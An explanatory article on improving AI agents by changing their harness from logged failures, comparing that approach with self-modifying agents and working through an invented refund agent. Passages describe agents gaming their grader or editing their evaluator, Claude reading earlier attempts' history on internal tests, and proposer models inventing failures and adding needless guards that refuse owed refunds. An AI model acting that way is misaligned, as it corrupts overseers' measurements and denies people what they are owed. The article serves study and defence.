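# Improving AI agents from logged failures, compared with agents that rewrite their own code

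## Agents, harnesses and the ways to improve them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, taking actions such as querying a database, running a command or sending a payment. Developers can improve an agent by retraining the model, which changes its weights (the numbers set by training), or they can leave the weights alone and change the software around the model. One way to change the software is for developers to log the agent's failures, turn them into tests and keep only the changes that pass. Another is for the agent to rewrite its own code, including the code it uses to make later changes.

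Engineers call everything around the model the *harness*, and usually define it by the equation agent = model + harness. Trivedy (2026) popularised this equation in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, written for LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase in its title to February 2026, and many researchers still write "scaffold" instead of "harness". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares the equation to Newton's F = ma, which is also useful even though it leaves its terms undefined. The equation is useful here because it separates work on the model, which changes the weights, from work on the harness, which does not.

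A language model takes in text (or images, or sound) and puts out text. By itself it cannot run code, look anything up or keep a record from one call to the next. Even a chat window needs a loop that stores the earlier messages and adds the new one. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context (the text that the model reads at its next step) and calls the model again. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes the harness as three procedures: one selects the model's input, one carries out its actions and updates the state of the task, and one determines when the run ends. By that definition, retry rules, output limits and stopping rules are all part of the harness.

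These details can matter a good deal. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test on SWE-Bench Mobile, a software-engineering benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness, OpenCode, and 12% in another, Cursor. The test had only 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in OpenCode and six in Cursor. Similarly, Trivedy reports that LangChain moved its coding agent from the top 30 to the top five on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by changing only the harness, though this is a company's account of its own product.

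### What can change while the weights stay fixed

One invented example is a customer-support agent at an online shop that can look up an order, fetch the refund policy, pay a refund and hand the conversation to a human. The shop has logged 1,000 conversations, including 120 failures, such as a customer not getting a refund that the shop owed, or getting one that it did not owe.

The shop's developers could start with the prompt, which sets out the agent's role and the refund rules in ordinary sentences. They could also edit its memory, which is what it carries from one conversation to the next, such as a note that one courier's tracking page runs a day late. Tool definitions are the names, descriptions and argument formats of the tools the model can call, and a clearer label on the refund amount field might prevent a whole class of errors. Tool policy is the set of rules on which tools the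 agent may call, when, with what arguments and how often. In the invented shop, the agent may pay only one refund per order and needs a person's approval for refunds above $100. The control loop determines how many steps the agent can take, how it responds to tool errors and when a summary replaces old messages. Final checks run when the agent tries to finish, and can send it back to work.

Some of these parts are text and some are code, which affects whether a rule is enforced. If the invented agent's prompt forbids a second refund on the same order, the model can still attempt one, but if the tool policy forbids it in code, the call fails whatever the model writes. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes the general point that plain-text safety rules are not enforced unless code blocks the disallowed calls.

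To count as an improvement, an edit also has to last. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, separate an agent's configuration (its weights and its harness) from its passing state, such as a half-finished plan for its current task. A customer who explains a problem twice may get a better answer the second time, but that improvement is lost when the conversation ends. Ren and colleagues add that changes to the harness are typically faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the weights.

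### The loop from a failure to a release

The improvement loop begins with ordinary use. Each run of the agent on one task is a *rollout*, and it produces a *trace*, the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and outcome. The outcome must be recorded separately because the agent's closing message can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

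A *grader*, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. Programs are cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they tend to reject good answers in an unexpected form. Models handle free text better, but developers have to check their verdicts against human ones. People set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

The next step is diagnosis. Suppose someone at the invented shop reads the 120 failed traces and finds several in which the payment tool timed out but the agent told the customer that the money was on its way. A *proposer*, the person or model that writes a candidate change, then adds a check to the harness that looks for the payment in the shop's records before the agent confirms a refund. The developers run the old and new versions on an evaluation suite, a fixed set of tasks with graders. The suite has to include tasks that the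 old version handled, because the check might also hold up refunds that went through properly. A task that the old version handled and the new one fails is a *regression*. If the new version passes, the shop releases it, and it begins to produce its own traces.

### The loop as a constrained problem

Shah and Kathrotia write the aim of the loop as an optimisation problem:

$$
\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; \tau \sim P(\cdot \mid x;\, M_\theta,\, h)}\,[R_x(\tau)]
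\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le B_{\text{tok}}, \quad \mathcal{G}_{\text{val}}(h, h_0) = 1
$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $M_\theta$ is the model, with its weights $\theta$ frozen.
- $h$ is a harness and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of harnesses open to the search. Shah and Kathrotia divide $h$ into four modules: context and state, agent control, action interface, and verification and recovery.
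- $x$ is a task, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of tasks that the agent will meet.
- $\tau$ is the trace of one run. It comes from a probability distribution $P$ because the same model in the same harness can handle the same task differently each time.
- $R_x(\tau)$ is the grader's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the long-run share of runs that succeed.
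- $C(\tau)$ is the cost of a run in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and $B_{\text{tok}}$ is the ceiling on its average.
- $\mathcal{G}_{\text{val}}(h, h_0)$ is the acceptance test, which compares a candidate with the starting harness $h_0$. It equals 1 if the edited code really runs and the candidate does no worse on a held-out set of validation tasks.

In the logs, the invented refund agent succeeded on 880 of 1,000 tasks with its current harness, or 88%. This figure estimates the harness's expected success rate, and it applies to next month only if next month's customers resemble last month's. A proposer working from a few traces can easily write rules that work for those traces but for little else, so the acceptance test uses other tasks.

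The formula gives every failure the same weight because $R$ is either 0 or 1. A reply that the grader fails for rudeness counts as much as a refund paid to a thief. A shop that cares about the difference has to account for it elsewhere, probably in the tool policy or in a stricter acceptance test.

Developers consider the no-regression condition very important. According to Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, an evaluation suite is mainly meant to give confidence that a new prompt, tool format or model has made nothing worse, which matters more than a 2% gain. "No worse" can mean either that no individual task regresses or, less strictly, that the overall pass rate doesn't fall. A candidate that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others meets only the looser condition.

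Because nobody can search every possible harness, Shah and Kathrotia approximate the search by changing one module at a time, keeping the others fixed, and then merging the results. Their formula also has no symbol for the searcher. This omission matters only if the searcher changes between rounds, as it does in some systems.

### Five arrangements

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) sorts systems of this kind along nine dimensions, including how often updates happen and how much past experience goes into each. Three questions matter most for comparing learning from logs with self-rewriting: who proposes the change, what can be edited, and who controls the grader. Shah and Kathrotia single out much the same three. The table applies them to five arrangements, and its last column includes the grader wherever a machine proposes the change.

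| Arrangement | Who proposes | What is editable | What stays out of the proposer's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person edits from logs | Developers | The whole harness | Little; the same team often writes the grader |
| An optimiser tunes text | A search program, often with a model that writes the candidates | Prompts, worked examples, settings | The code that runs the agent; the grader |
| A separate coding agent edits the harness | A second agent | Harness code as well as text | The second agent's own code; the grader |
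| The same model edits its own harness | The agent's own model | Parts that people have declared open | The improvement procedure; the grader |
| An agent edits its own code and its improver | The agent | Its own code, with some or all of the improver | The grader and, usually, the rule for choosing which version to build on |

The "improver" in the last row is the part of a system that reads results and writes the next change. The rows are ordered by how much of its own improvement the agent takes over, not by the size of the edits. For example, a separate coding agent with access to the whole harness can change far more lines than a model allowed to edit only a few declared parts.

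Developers built widely used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI by editing their harnesses by hand. A person can tell which failures matter, but hand editing is slow, and a harness that suits one model may work poorly with the next. Shah and Kathrotia also cite audits of dozens of human-maintained releases in which manual tuning frequently stalled or broke tasks that had worked before. An optimiser that tunes text can try many more wordings than a person would. In the invented shop, it could rewrite the refund rules, but adding the check against the payment records would require a tool that can write code, such as a separate coding agent.

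*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose small edits to declared parts of the harness it runs in. The Darwin Gödel Machine, at the far end of the table, is a coding agent that rewrites its own codebase and keeps its earlier versions to branch from. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected reward.

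### Where self-modification begins

From here on, "self-modifying agent" means an agent that edits its own code, including the code it uses to make later edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine only partly fits this definition. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the machine can change the coding agent that carries out each edit, but not the handwritten step that analyses its results and issues the instruction for the next edit. Their own system makes that step editable too, by putting the agent that does the tasks and the agent that writes the changes into a single editable program.

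Self-Harness falls just short of the line between agents improved by a fixed procedure and agents that can change that procedure. The model writes its proposals while running in the current harness, so an accepted edit alters the conditions under which it writes the next one. But the human-written procedure that groups the failures, requests proposals and tests them stays fixed. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent, falls just over the line because its improver's prompt and procedure are among the editable files, although a protected core limits each edit to 12 files and runs the acceptance test.

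Borderline cases will recur because the same code can be part of both the agent and the improver. Suppose the example refund agent has a routine that shortens long conversations, and the proposer uses the same routine to shorten traces before reading them. Editing that routine changes both the agent and the improver. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends identifying which part of the outer search or evaluation stays fixed, rather than classifying an edit by its file.

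Control of the grader is a separate issue. The quickest way to reduce the invented shop's 120 failures to zero is to edit the grader until it passes every conversation. *L3M* (2026) notes that any agent able to change its evaluator can raise its score by changing what is measured. A human team that grades its own work can do the same. For automated loops, Shah and Kathrotia want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage outside the agent's workspace. According to *Dalek* (2026), the AI researcher Lilian Weng would also keep permission controls outside the loop. Even the *Hyperagents* experiments keep evaluation fixed, although Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify it too.

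## From logged failures to a diagnosis

Developers cannot tell what to change from a list of failed runs alone. In the invented shop, two customers might each receive a refund they were not owed, one because the refund policy never reached the model and the other because the model read the policy but issued the refund anyway. These failures need different repairs. To tell them apart, developers need detailed traces and an orderly way of reading them.

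### What a trace has to record

Developers can find most faults in ordinary software by reading the code. In *The agent improvement loop starts with a trace*, a guide for LangChain, Crowder (2026) points out that an agent's code determines only what the agent may do, so developers need the trace to find out what it did.

OpenAI's worked example, *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, shows roughly the minimum to log. It records every model call and tool call as a separate entry, with the start and end times, the model's name and settings, the full messages in and out, the number of tokens and any error. It also gives the agent's configuration a single version number, covering the prompt, model settings and tool policy, so that developers can tell whether a failure came from the current prompt or an older one.

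For the invented refund agent, the trace should also include the order record the lookup tool returned, the amount and currency the agent passed to the payment tool, the payment that then appears in the shop's own records, and any customer feedback. A complaint may arrive two weeks after the conversation, so it must include the conversation's identifier.

A tool can report success even when the action failed, so its report can't replace checking the outcome. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, in which an agent had to send a payment request. The agent left out the recipient's email address, which the documentation required. The harness caught the resulting error and returned the status "success", so the agent declared the task complete although no payment request existed. Poor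 records seem to be common. Chen and colleagues studied the development history of 30 open-source agents and found flaws in logging, tools and control loops in nearly all of them.

The text that the model read at each step is easy to overlook, because the harness assembles it afresh every time from the prompt, the memory and earlier tool results. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-to-Architecture*, ask developers to log this text and the source of each part of it. In the shop, that would separate four situations that all end in a wrong refund:

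- Nobody ever wrote the refund rule down.
- The harness held the rule but never looked it up.
- The harness looked the rule up but lost it before the model's next step, perhaps in a summary.
- The model read the rule and did not follow it.

### Finding failures among successful runs

Most runs of a working agent succeed, so developers have to look for the failures. They can follow up complaints, run graders over the logs or read a random sample, and each method finds a different mix of failures.

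Complaints reveal failures that users care about, but users report only what they notice and dislike. A customer will probably complain if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but probably not if it grants one by mistake. If the shop used only complaints to improve the agent, the agent would approve refunds more and more readily.

Graders can check every conversation, but only for the problems that the people who wrote them anticipated. A program that compares each payment with the price of the order will catch wrong amounts but miss every refund on an order too old to qualify. A model used as a grader can check for more, but it can miss convincing errors. Crowder's example is a legal research agent that cites plausible but inaccurate precedents, which only a reviewer who knows the law would catch.

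In a random sample, every conversation is equally likely to be read, so the sample can give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate and reveal problems that nobody expected. But finding failures this way is slow. If 12% of conversations fail, a reader has to go through 100 of them to find about 12 failures, and about 61% of samples that size will contain no example of a fault that occurs in one conversation in 200.

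It therefore makes sense to collect failures from complaints and graders, and to use a random sample to estimate how common they are. The sample should include conversations that the grader passed, so that failures it missed can be found. In the invented shop, staff compared all 1,000 conversations with the order and payment records, so the 120 failures are a full count. A larger shop would have to estimate the number.

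### Reading, naming and counting

Error analysis starts with a person reading each failed trace from the beginning and writing one sentence about the first thing that went wrong. The first error matters most because later ones often follow from it. Suppose the refund agent pays a refund without checking the order date, the customer asks whether the order was eligible, and the agent makes up an exception to justify the payment. The made-up exception is more striking, but the agent would not have invented it if it had checked the date.

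The notes should describe actions, such as "paid before looking at the order date", because a note like "careless" could cover almost anything. After a few dozen traces, the reader sorts the notes into groups, names each group after its cause, and then goes through all the traces again with those names fixed. Failures that fit no group go under "other". In the invented shop, the count comes out as follows:

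| First thing that went wrong | Failures | Share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a refund without checking the order date | 46 | 38% |
| The agent refunded the wrong amount or used the wrong currency | 26 | 22% |
| The agent ended the conversation before the payment tool confirmed the refund | 18 | 15% |
| Other | 30 | 25% |

The timeouts from the earlier example, where the agent promised money that had not gone out, belong in the third row.

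These counts depend on the rule for assigning causes. Wang and colleagues used a different rule in each of their three test environments. On AppWorld, they checked a list of causes in a fixed order and gave each failed task the first one that matched. They warn that an earlier cause can hide a later one. The shop's table has the same weakness. A refund with no date check and the wrong currency appears only in the first row, so more than 26 refunds may have had a wrong amount or currency.

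Fixing one cause of failure can reveal others that it had hidden. In the AppWorld tests, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, at first failed 384 tasks because it could not produce or run valid calls to the apps. Wang and colleagues report that after the harness changes, it completed 216 of these tasks, failed 150 for other reasons, such as choosing the wrong object or making the wrong edit, and failed only 18 in the original way. Developers therefore have to count failures again after each fix.

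They should also report each cause as a share of all conversations, as Wang and colleagues do with their test tasks. If the shop eliminated the 46 date failures and changed nothing else, wrong amounts would rise from 22% to 35% of failures, even though there would still be 26 in every 1,000 conversations.

### Locating the responsible step

Reading logs by hand becomes impractical when runs are long. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a trace may contain hundreds of steps, with the fatal error introduced by a single early one. Researchers call the automatic search for that step *failure attribution*. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task for a transcript in which annotators have marked the earliest step $e$ whose error caused the failure. A method predicts a step $\hat{e}$, and its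 *step accuracy* is $P(\hat{e} = e)$, the share of failures for which it picks the marked step. Where several agents work together, researchers also report *agent accuracy*, the share of failures for which the predicted step belongs to the same agent as the marked one. This is easier to get right because one agent may take many steps.

Shah and Kathrotia describe several techniques for finding the step that caused a failure. One is to compare two traces of the same task, one where the agent passed and one where it failed. In the passing run, the refund agent might look up the order, fetch the policy and decline the refund. In the failing run, it might look up the order and pay the refund immediately, which points to the missing policy lookup. This technique needs at least one successful run, and the two runs may also differ in many ways unrelated to the failure.

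Another technique works backwards from the wrong result. Suppose the shop refunded 80 pounds on an order of 80 dollars. The payment call contained the wrong currency, so the investigator checks the step where the agent chose the currency, then the order record the agent used. If the record gave the price without a currency, the fault is in the lookup tool. If it gave dollars, the model misread it.

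A program can also sort many failures by their error signatures, which are patterns in the error messages from tools and graders, as Self-Harness does. This method suits coding agents, whose failed tests print errors, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents can also fail silently. A refund on an expired order produces no error message. The shop would have to create a signature for it, for instance with a script that flags every refund paid without a prior date check.

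The simplest automatic method is to give a model the trace and ask where the run went wrong, but this does not work very well. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests it on failed attempts at web research and other assistant tasks. The model is shown the whole trace at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly halves it to narrow down the location of the error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* calls the resulting step accuracy "miserable", even for the leading models tested. Chen and colleagues put the typical step accuracy of more recent methods at 45–52%, so they still pick the wrong step about half the time.

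Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes step labels as often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can take expert knowledge. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by combining several annotators' views of each failure, and also scores the reasons a model gives for choosing a step. Those reasons are arguably more useful to a developer than the step number, because the same step can fail for reasons that need different repairs.

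Chen and colleagues raised step accuracy by giving the model a better-organised trace. Their system, HarnessFix, first turns the raw log into numbered steps and labels each with its role, its status and its effect on the outside world. It then links the steps to show where information came from and why the harness moved from one step to the next, and connects them to the prompts and lines of code behind them. A diagnosis agent starts from the failed result, follows the links back to a list of suspect steps, and examines each one before choosing. Because a single failure can be an accident, it merges diagnoses with the same cause before the system changes anything. In the AppWorld payment case, HarnessFix traces the failure to code that hid the error and to code that let the agent finish without evidence of a payment request.

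To test the diagnoses, three annotators labelled 80 failed runs. Given only the raw trace, the system found the right step in 55% of them. This rose to 70% when the information links were added, to 77.5% when the control links were added, and to 85% when the steps were connected to the code. The 55% is a better baseline than the figures for other methods because it comes from the same runs. With only 80 runs, the 85% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

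The better diagnoses also seem to lead to better repairs. The table shows the share of test tasks that agents running on GPT-5 mini completed with the starting harness, with a version of HarnessFix that used plain summaries of the traces, and with the full system.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | HarnessFix with trace summaries only | Full HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 43.3% | 51.1% | 61.7% |
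| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 45.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 36.7% | 38.1% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified (command line) | 17.6% | 21.6% | 26.5% |

Without the detailed diagnosis, HarnessFix loses more than half of its gain on all four benchmarks. It loses even more if it keeps the diagnosis but can edit the harness freely instead of choosing from a list of limited repairs, so a good diagnosis is evidently of little use if the edit that follows is too broad. Some of the test sets are also small. The gain on Terminal-Bench, for example, is about three tasks out of 34.

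### Harness fault, model limit or chance slip

Developers who know which step caused a failure still have to decide whether the problem lies in the harness. The model may instead be unable to do what the step required, or it may have made a mistake that it would not normally repeat.

The obvious test for a slip is to run the task again. In the invented shop, the developers re-run the 30 "other" failures against a copy of the records, so that no money moves. Twenty now succeed and ten fail again. The 20 look like chance slips, but one re-run is weak evidence. A fault that occurs half the time will be missed by a single re-run half the time, but by five re-runs only once in 32. The shop should keep the 20 in its log in case they later form a pattern, but should not write rules for them yet. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a proposer looking at one failure at a time will write a new rule for every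 slip, until the instructions grow long and contradict one another.

For failures that recur, Shah and Kathrotia compare what the model attempted with what happened. They attribute the failure to the harness if the model chose the right action but a tool rejected its format, a summary omitted an instruction, or the run ended before the final check. If the tools worked, the information stayed in the context, and the model still got the substance wrong on every try, they treat the failure as a limit of the model and propose no change to the harness.

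That last rule is probably too strict. In Trace-to-Architecture, one of the tasks that guided changes to the harness asks the agent to pick the animal with the shortest life. The harness supplied a note with typical life spans, yet the model chose a frog egg, at six years, over a baby mouse, at four. It failed again after the developers' agent added this comparison to the note as a worked example. By Shah and Kathrotia's test, this would be a limit of the model. The next version of the harness sorted the animals by life span in code and put the ranking in the model's input, and the agent then got this task and five similar ones right. The refund agent's 46 date failures may be similar. If the model has the order date and the refund period in its input and still pays, more explanation in the prompt may not help, but a few lines of code can compare the dates.

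A fault can also come from a poor fit between a harness and a particular model. Chen and colleagues used HarnessFix to repair the GAIA harness based on GPT-5 mini's failures, then tested the repaired harness with four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All four improved by 5.5 to 9.5 points. When HarnessFix repaired the harness for each of those models directly, they gained 14.5 to 17.7 points. Some of the flaws therefore affected every model, but much of the benefit came from repairs suited to the model in use.

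### Checking a diagnosis against other runs

An explanation that fits the failures may also fit many successful runs. If the refund agent skipped the policy lookup in most of its failures but also in hundreds of conversations that went well, the case that skipping it caused the failures is weaker. In Trace-to-Architecture, the development agent, Claude Opus 5, reads a few traces from each group of failures and writes down a suspected cause, the conditions under which it should apply and the evidence for it. It then searches the other traces, including the successful ones, for cases that contradict the explanation. If the agent cannot determine the cause from the records, it marks the failure as unresolved and may change what the harness logs before trying a fix.

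On ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for simple science experiments, 27 of the 178 starting runs ended with the worst possible score of −100. In 24 of these, the last action was a "focus on" command. The development agent hypothesized that focusing on an object submits it as an answer, so choosing the wrong object ends the run. It then found one run where the task agent focused on the same object twice without penalty, and another where the environment rejected the command because the object was not in the room. These cases ruled out a ban on repeated focusing and narrowed the explanation to focusing on objects that were present but wrong.

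Wang and colleagues tested the system with three task models on ScienceWorld, AppWorld and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Averaged over the three environments, it beat the best competing method by 12.7 points with Qwen3.5-27B, 6.2 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 30.3 with Qwen3.5-9B, which started with by far the lowest scores. With DeepSeek, it fell slightly behind on two of the five test sets.

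Those comparisons involve whole systems, so they cannot isolate the effect of the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues came closer with a narrower experiment on Meta-Harness, an existing system in which a coding agent rewrites the harness. They replaced only its instructions for making revisions and kept the starting harness, the models and the budget the same. The new instructions told the agent to group the failures, diagnose them, and state in advance what each edit should improve and what it must leave intact. The average ScienceWorld score rose by 21.6 points, and all three runs with the new instructions beat all three with the old ones. Some of the gain may have come from planning for tests, which the new instructions also cover.

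In the same set of experiments, Meta-Harness did no better on average when it kept its old instructions but started from a harness with more detailed records and some extra support functions. Careful diagnosis requires detailed traces, but they seem to do little for a proposer that has no method for using them.

### Fixes for failures that never happened

A proposer can also diagnose a failure where none exists. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple board game in which they knew the right answer was to change nothing. They gave each of five models logs of the game and a menu of guards to add to the harness. One guard blocked violations of an unnamed "special rule". The game's move generator could not produce such a violation, so the guard was useful only when the researchers inserted a violation by hand.

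When the researchers inserted a violation into the logs, the models switched the guard on in all 60 runs. They never switched it on when the logs contained only ordinary legal moves. When every move was legal but some games visited the same square more than once, the models switched the guard on in 15 of 60 runs and cited a violation that had not occurred. In one explanation, a model wrote that repeated moves to a position "likely violate a special-rule", though the log marked all those moves as legal.

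The effect depended on three conditions, and removing any one of them brought the number of invented failures to zero. The pattern had to resemble a rule from real board games; three other regularities, such as moves along one diagonal, produced no false alarms in 180 runs. The instructions had to leave open whether the list of rules was complete, and they had to tell the model that it was looking at failing games. The result comes from one toy game, and a single model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so it doesn't establish a general rate. But a proposer is in much the same position when it is given a folder of "failures" and told to fix them.

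Repeated rounds made the problem harder to contain. Wang and colleagues also ran a loop that could add guards but never remove them, and that accepted any change that did not lower the score. Here the instructions no longer presupposed failures, and each prompt reported a perfect score. Even so, the useless guard was in place in one of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. If a proposer adds such a guard with probability $q$ in each round, the chance that it is in place after $k$ rounds is

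$$
1 - (1 - q)^k
$$

The measured average of $q = 0.05$ gives 19% after four rounds, close to the 11 in 60 (18%) that the researchers saw. But two of the five models accounted for ten of the 11 cases, so the rate for a given proposer could be much higher or lower.

In the game, the extra guard did no harm because it never blocked a legal move. In a support agent, an extra guard could do harm. Suppose several customers in the failure log had ordered the same item twice, and a proposer treats this as fraud and blocks refunds on repeat orders. The agent would then refuse refunds that the shop owed to customers who had simply bought two of something.

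Requiring a higher score did not always keep the useless guard out. In two of 60 runs, it was adopted in a bundle with repairs that did help. The rule that worked credited a new guard only if the proposer could cite a specific run in which a failure had occurred and the guard would have stopped it. Under that rule, the loop never adopted the useless guard and still adopted both useful repairs in all 60 runs. The game had a program that could confirm every violation with certainty. The invented shop could confirm a wrong amount by checking the payment records, but it would have to rely on someone's judgement for a complaint about the agent's tone.

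## Building tests from logged failures

Once developers know why the refund agent paid out on an expired order, they need to check that a fix works. The original conversation is over and the money has gone out, so they have to recreate the situation as a test they can run repeatedly on any version of the agent.

### From one failure to a repeatable test

In one of the 46 date failures at the invented shop, a customer asked for a refund on a $60 jacket 45 days after buying it. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, but the agent issued the refund without checking the order date.

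The test starts from a copy of the shop's records as they stood before the agent's first action. It must also set the date the agent sees to the day of the conversation. Otherwise, within a month, a test about a ten-day-old order would become a test about an expired one. Every run needs a fresh copy, because leftovers from one run can affect the next. Anthropic reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Restoring the state is harder for software tasks, which also depend on installed packages and environment settings. The system in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) repeats the recorded set-up steps, in order, in a fresh container. If a package is missing, it installs the right version without changing the program under test.

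Tests need stand-ins for the agent's tools, since a test should not pay out real money. The simplest stand-in returns the logged results in their original order. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, points out that this breaks when a new version of the agent makes two lookups in a different order, because each lookup receives the other's result. Song's stand-ins instead choose a result by the arguments of the call and the simulated state, so looking up an order after a refund would show it as refunded. The log covers only the calls that the old version made, so if the new version makes other calls, developers need a working simulation of the tool.

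How much of the run to replay depends on what has changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays some steps from the record and runs the others with new code. In one of its six incidents, an agent issued a refund equal to the order number instead of the price. The test for this incident sends the model's recorded request to the new payment tool and checks that the tool blocks it. All six tests failed the old code and passed the fix. When Chawla and Koul replayed every step, including the payment tool's result, the tests failed the fixed code as well, because the new code never ran. They wrote the incidents, fixes and tests themselves and simulated the model, so the experiment shows that the method works but not how many faults it would catch in practice. The method also suits changes to a tool better than changes to a prompt. A new prompt may lead the model to make a different request,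 so the model has to run live.

The customer's replies depend on what the agent writes, so a recording can't supply them either. Developers usually have a second model play the customer and tell it what the customer wants, knows and will do if refused. In the jacket test, the simulated customer might insist that another employee had promised the refund. Without such instructions, the test will probably be too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less when the conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that results depend on which model plays the user, so the shop should use the same one for every version it compares. The shop should also read some of the simulated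 conversations, because *UserProxyBench* (2026), which grades simulated users on how well they follow their instructions, found that their most common failure hardly affects the agent's score.

Success should depend mainly on the end state. In the jacket test, the payment records must show no refund for the order, and no other order may have changed. The grader shouldn't require specific wording, such as "this order is outside our refund period", or a fixed order of tool calls. Anthropic found that tests of exact steps break easily, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. A test may also have more than one acceptable end state. Here the agent could decline the refund or hand the customer to a person, so Song would list both as passing. Designers can still miss an acceptable outcome. On an airline task in τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude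 Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one, and the grader failed it.

Checking the end state isn't enough, because an agent could leave the records correct but wrongly tell the customer that the money was on its way. The jacket test therefore also needs to check what the agent told the customer.

Before adding the test to the suite, developers should run both the current agent and a correct solution on it. The current agent should fail. If it passes repeatedly, either the test has not reproduced the problem or the original failure was due to chance. Even a repeated failure is not conclusive. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) notes that a failure can recur even if the replay has not preserved the original context. The correct solution can be a short script that looks up the order, declines the refund and explains why. If the script fails,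 the fault is in the test. Anthropic similarly warns that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many tries, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model.

The jacket test also needs a counterpart in which the customer asks for a refund after 20 days and the shop owes it, because an agent that refused every refund would pass all 46 tests built from the date failures. Anthropic had this problem with its tests of web search in its chat product, which needed questions that Claude should answer from memory as well as questions that Claude should look up.

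### Tests written by models

Writing 120 tests by hand takes a long time, so developers may want a model to draft them. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how good model-written tests are and whether they help. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from real software projects, where hidden tests determine whether a fix is correct.

In one system, a test agent reads the bug report and the faulty code and writes a test without seeing any attempted fix. The system accepts the test only if the faulty code fails it, and then freezes it. A separate repair agent writes a fix and can revise it up to five times based on the test results, but cannot edit the test. This separation is useful because an agent that writes both may make the same mistake twice. If it overlooks empty lists, for example, its fix won't handle them and its test won't check for them, so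 the faulty fix will pass.

The table compares results with tests from different sources. Tao and colleagues used the same repair agent, an untrained Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, in every case. The middle column is the share of bug reports for which the test agent wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the project's own fix.

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
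| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4% |

Giving the repair agent poor tests was worse than giving it none. A test can fail on the faulty code because it checks for the wrong behaviour, and a repair agent that tries to pass it may ruin a good fix. After Tao and colleagues also trained the repair agent, it fixed 68.3% of the bugs when given no tests and 72.6% when given tests from the trained test agent, though writing tests and revising fixes took extra computation.

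Valid tests can still cover too little. When GPT-5.6 Sol used tests it had written to improve its own repairs, its score rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Using the hidden tests instead raised its Pro score to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro tasks often require several behaviours, while each generated test focuses on one.

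In normal use, their system can't check that a correct fix passes the test, because nobody has written the fix yet. At the invented shop, though, a person who knows the refund policy can state the right outcome for an order in a minute or so, long before anyone has repaired the agent. The shop can therefore let a model draft the starting state and the customer's instructions, and have a person approve the outcome.

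### Choosing graders and correcting their errors

Most suites need more than one kind of grader. The table compares the three main kinds.

| Grader | Cost per run | Typical errors | Use in the invented shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | Almost nothing | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form; misses anything nobody coded for | Was the right amount refunded? |
| Model judge | One or more model calls, plus human labels to check the judge | Gives different verdicts on the same run; accepts convincing mistakes | Did the agent describe the refund truthfully? |
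| Person | Minutes of skilled work | Tires; disagrees with other reviewers | Checking the judge and settling disputes |

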